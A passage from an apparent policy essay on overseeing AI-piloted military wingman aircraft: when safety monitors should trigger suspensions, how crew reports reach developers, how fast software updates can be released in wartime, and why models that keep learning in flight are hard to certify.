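- a wingman comes nearer to a crewed aircraft than the minimum distance
- the monitor fails to act when it should have
- a jet flies with a version that differs from its record
- the monitor intervenes three times in one week across a fleet of 150

The last figure is based on the safety case's assumption of about 30 interventions a year. At that rate, three or more would happen in the same week by chance about once in 50 weeks, so the squadrons would face roughly one needless suspension a year under the rule.

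The U.S. Air Force's 2022 instruction told programme managers to watch for aircraft that no longer match the approved configuration or are unsafe to fly, and to reduce the risk immediately or revoke the certificate. That works for a single damaged aircraft, but a faulty AI model is in every aircraft that loaded it, so the authority would have to withdraw approval from that version of the model, under a procedure in the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022).

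Reports from crews need a fixed route to the developers. A pilot could press a button to mark a strange manoeuvre, and the ground crew would download the data after landing. Someone in the squadron would add the pilot's account and any odd wear that maintainers had found, then send the file to the programme office, which is responsible for the list of hazards. The supplier would reproduce the event in simulation, add it permanently to the regression tests, and tell the pilot what it found, because crews who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting. The Air Force should own the recordings, because a supplier that loses the contract has little reason to give its successor a record of its own failures.

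### Weekly updates in wartime

An enemy who finds a weakness in the software will use it again the next day. If a new jamming method causes the loss of two uncrewed wingmen a week, waiting nine weeks for a tested fix would mean losing 18 aircraft, worth more than $500 million, and leaving crewed fighters without their help. In Ukraine, both sides have changed drone software and radio links within weeks to get round jamming.

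Some of the delay also comes from the approval process. According to the 2024 memorandum, a streamlined process led to a 77% improvement in software update time on the T-7A, a crewed trainer. The process's designers supplied that figure without giving the number of days, but it suggests that updates can be faster without dropping tests.

The argument for releasing versions more slowly is that each one needs enough flying hours to show that it is safe. At peacetime flying rates, 150 wingmen would need nine weeks on one version to fly the 5,400 hours without a monitor intervention that run-time assurance requires. One week without an intervention, about 580 hours, would rule out only rates above about one dangerous mistake in 190 hours. At that rate, with a monitor as reliable as the F-16's ground-collision system, the aircraft could have nine collisions per million hours, compared with a target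 of one.

In wartime, if each wingman flew three two-hour sorties a day, the fleet would log 5,400 hours in six days, just enough for a weekly update cycle. But every jet would have to load the new version on the first day, so any fault in it would reach the whole fleet at once. Trying the version on 15 jets first would be safer, but collecting the same hours would take two months.

The risk of a serious fault also grows with each update. If one update in 20 contains a hidden serious fault, a fleet that updates weekly has a 93% chance of receiving at least one such fault in a year, compared with 19% for a fleet that updates quarterly. Small updates to hand-written code are easier to check, as supporters of frequent release argue, but a little new training data can change a neural network's behaviour in situations unrelated to that data.

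I think the speed of release should depend on what the update touches:

| What changes | Wartime pace | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Threat data and radio settings within approved ranges | Daily | Automated checks, and the jet reads back what it loaded |
| A tactics model, with the monitor unchanged | Weekly | The wingman stays miles from crewed aircraft until the version has earned its hours |
| The rejoin network | Every few months | Regression flights and pilot training |
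| The monitor or the flight autonomy | Only when necessary | Full assessment |

Each jet should also be able to return to the previous software version within minutes, and crews should practise this. Commanders may fly missions when a timely assessment isn't feasible, but the same policy requires Department of the Air Force commands to ensure that the programme manager authorises every modification. A unit under attack could therefore fly an unassessed version but shouldn't write its own, and the programme office would have to be available at any hour to authorise changes.

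### Models that learn in flight

A network that kept learning during a sortie would remove the wait for updates. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which stops training before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, the roadmap calls for extra oversight of learning AI through in-flight monitoring and continued safety evaluation.

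Extra monitoring solves only part of the problem. Drift monitoring compares a network's current behaviour with its behaviour at the end of training, but a network that keeps learning has no fixed end of training. Its weights would differ from the approved file after the first sortie, so a maintainer checking the installed version would find a mismatch every time and couldn't tell whether learning or a corrupted load had caused it.

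If each jet learned by itself, the fleet could no longer pool its flying hours as evidence of safety. A fleet of 150 wingmen can combine their hours if they all run one fixed version. With 150 versions, a jet flying 200 hours a year would need 27 years to log 5,400 hours, and it would keep changing during that time. Pilots could not train for wingmen that each behave differently. An enemy could also try to manipulate what a jet learns, for example by repeatedly rewarding a manoeuvre that leads into a trap.

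Narrow forms of adaptation are easier to accept. An autopilot could estimate the jet's actual weight during take-off and correct its controls by up to 5%, and engineers could test both ends of that range beforehand. A network that rewrites its own tactics has no comparable range to test. A practical substitute is to collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and release it as a new version. Crews would wait days or weeks for the update, but engineers could test it before release and every jet would receive it.
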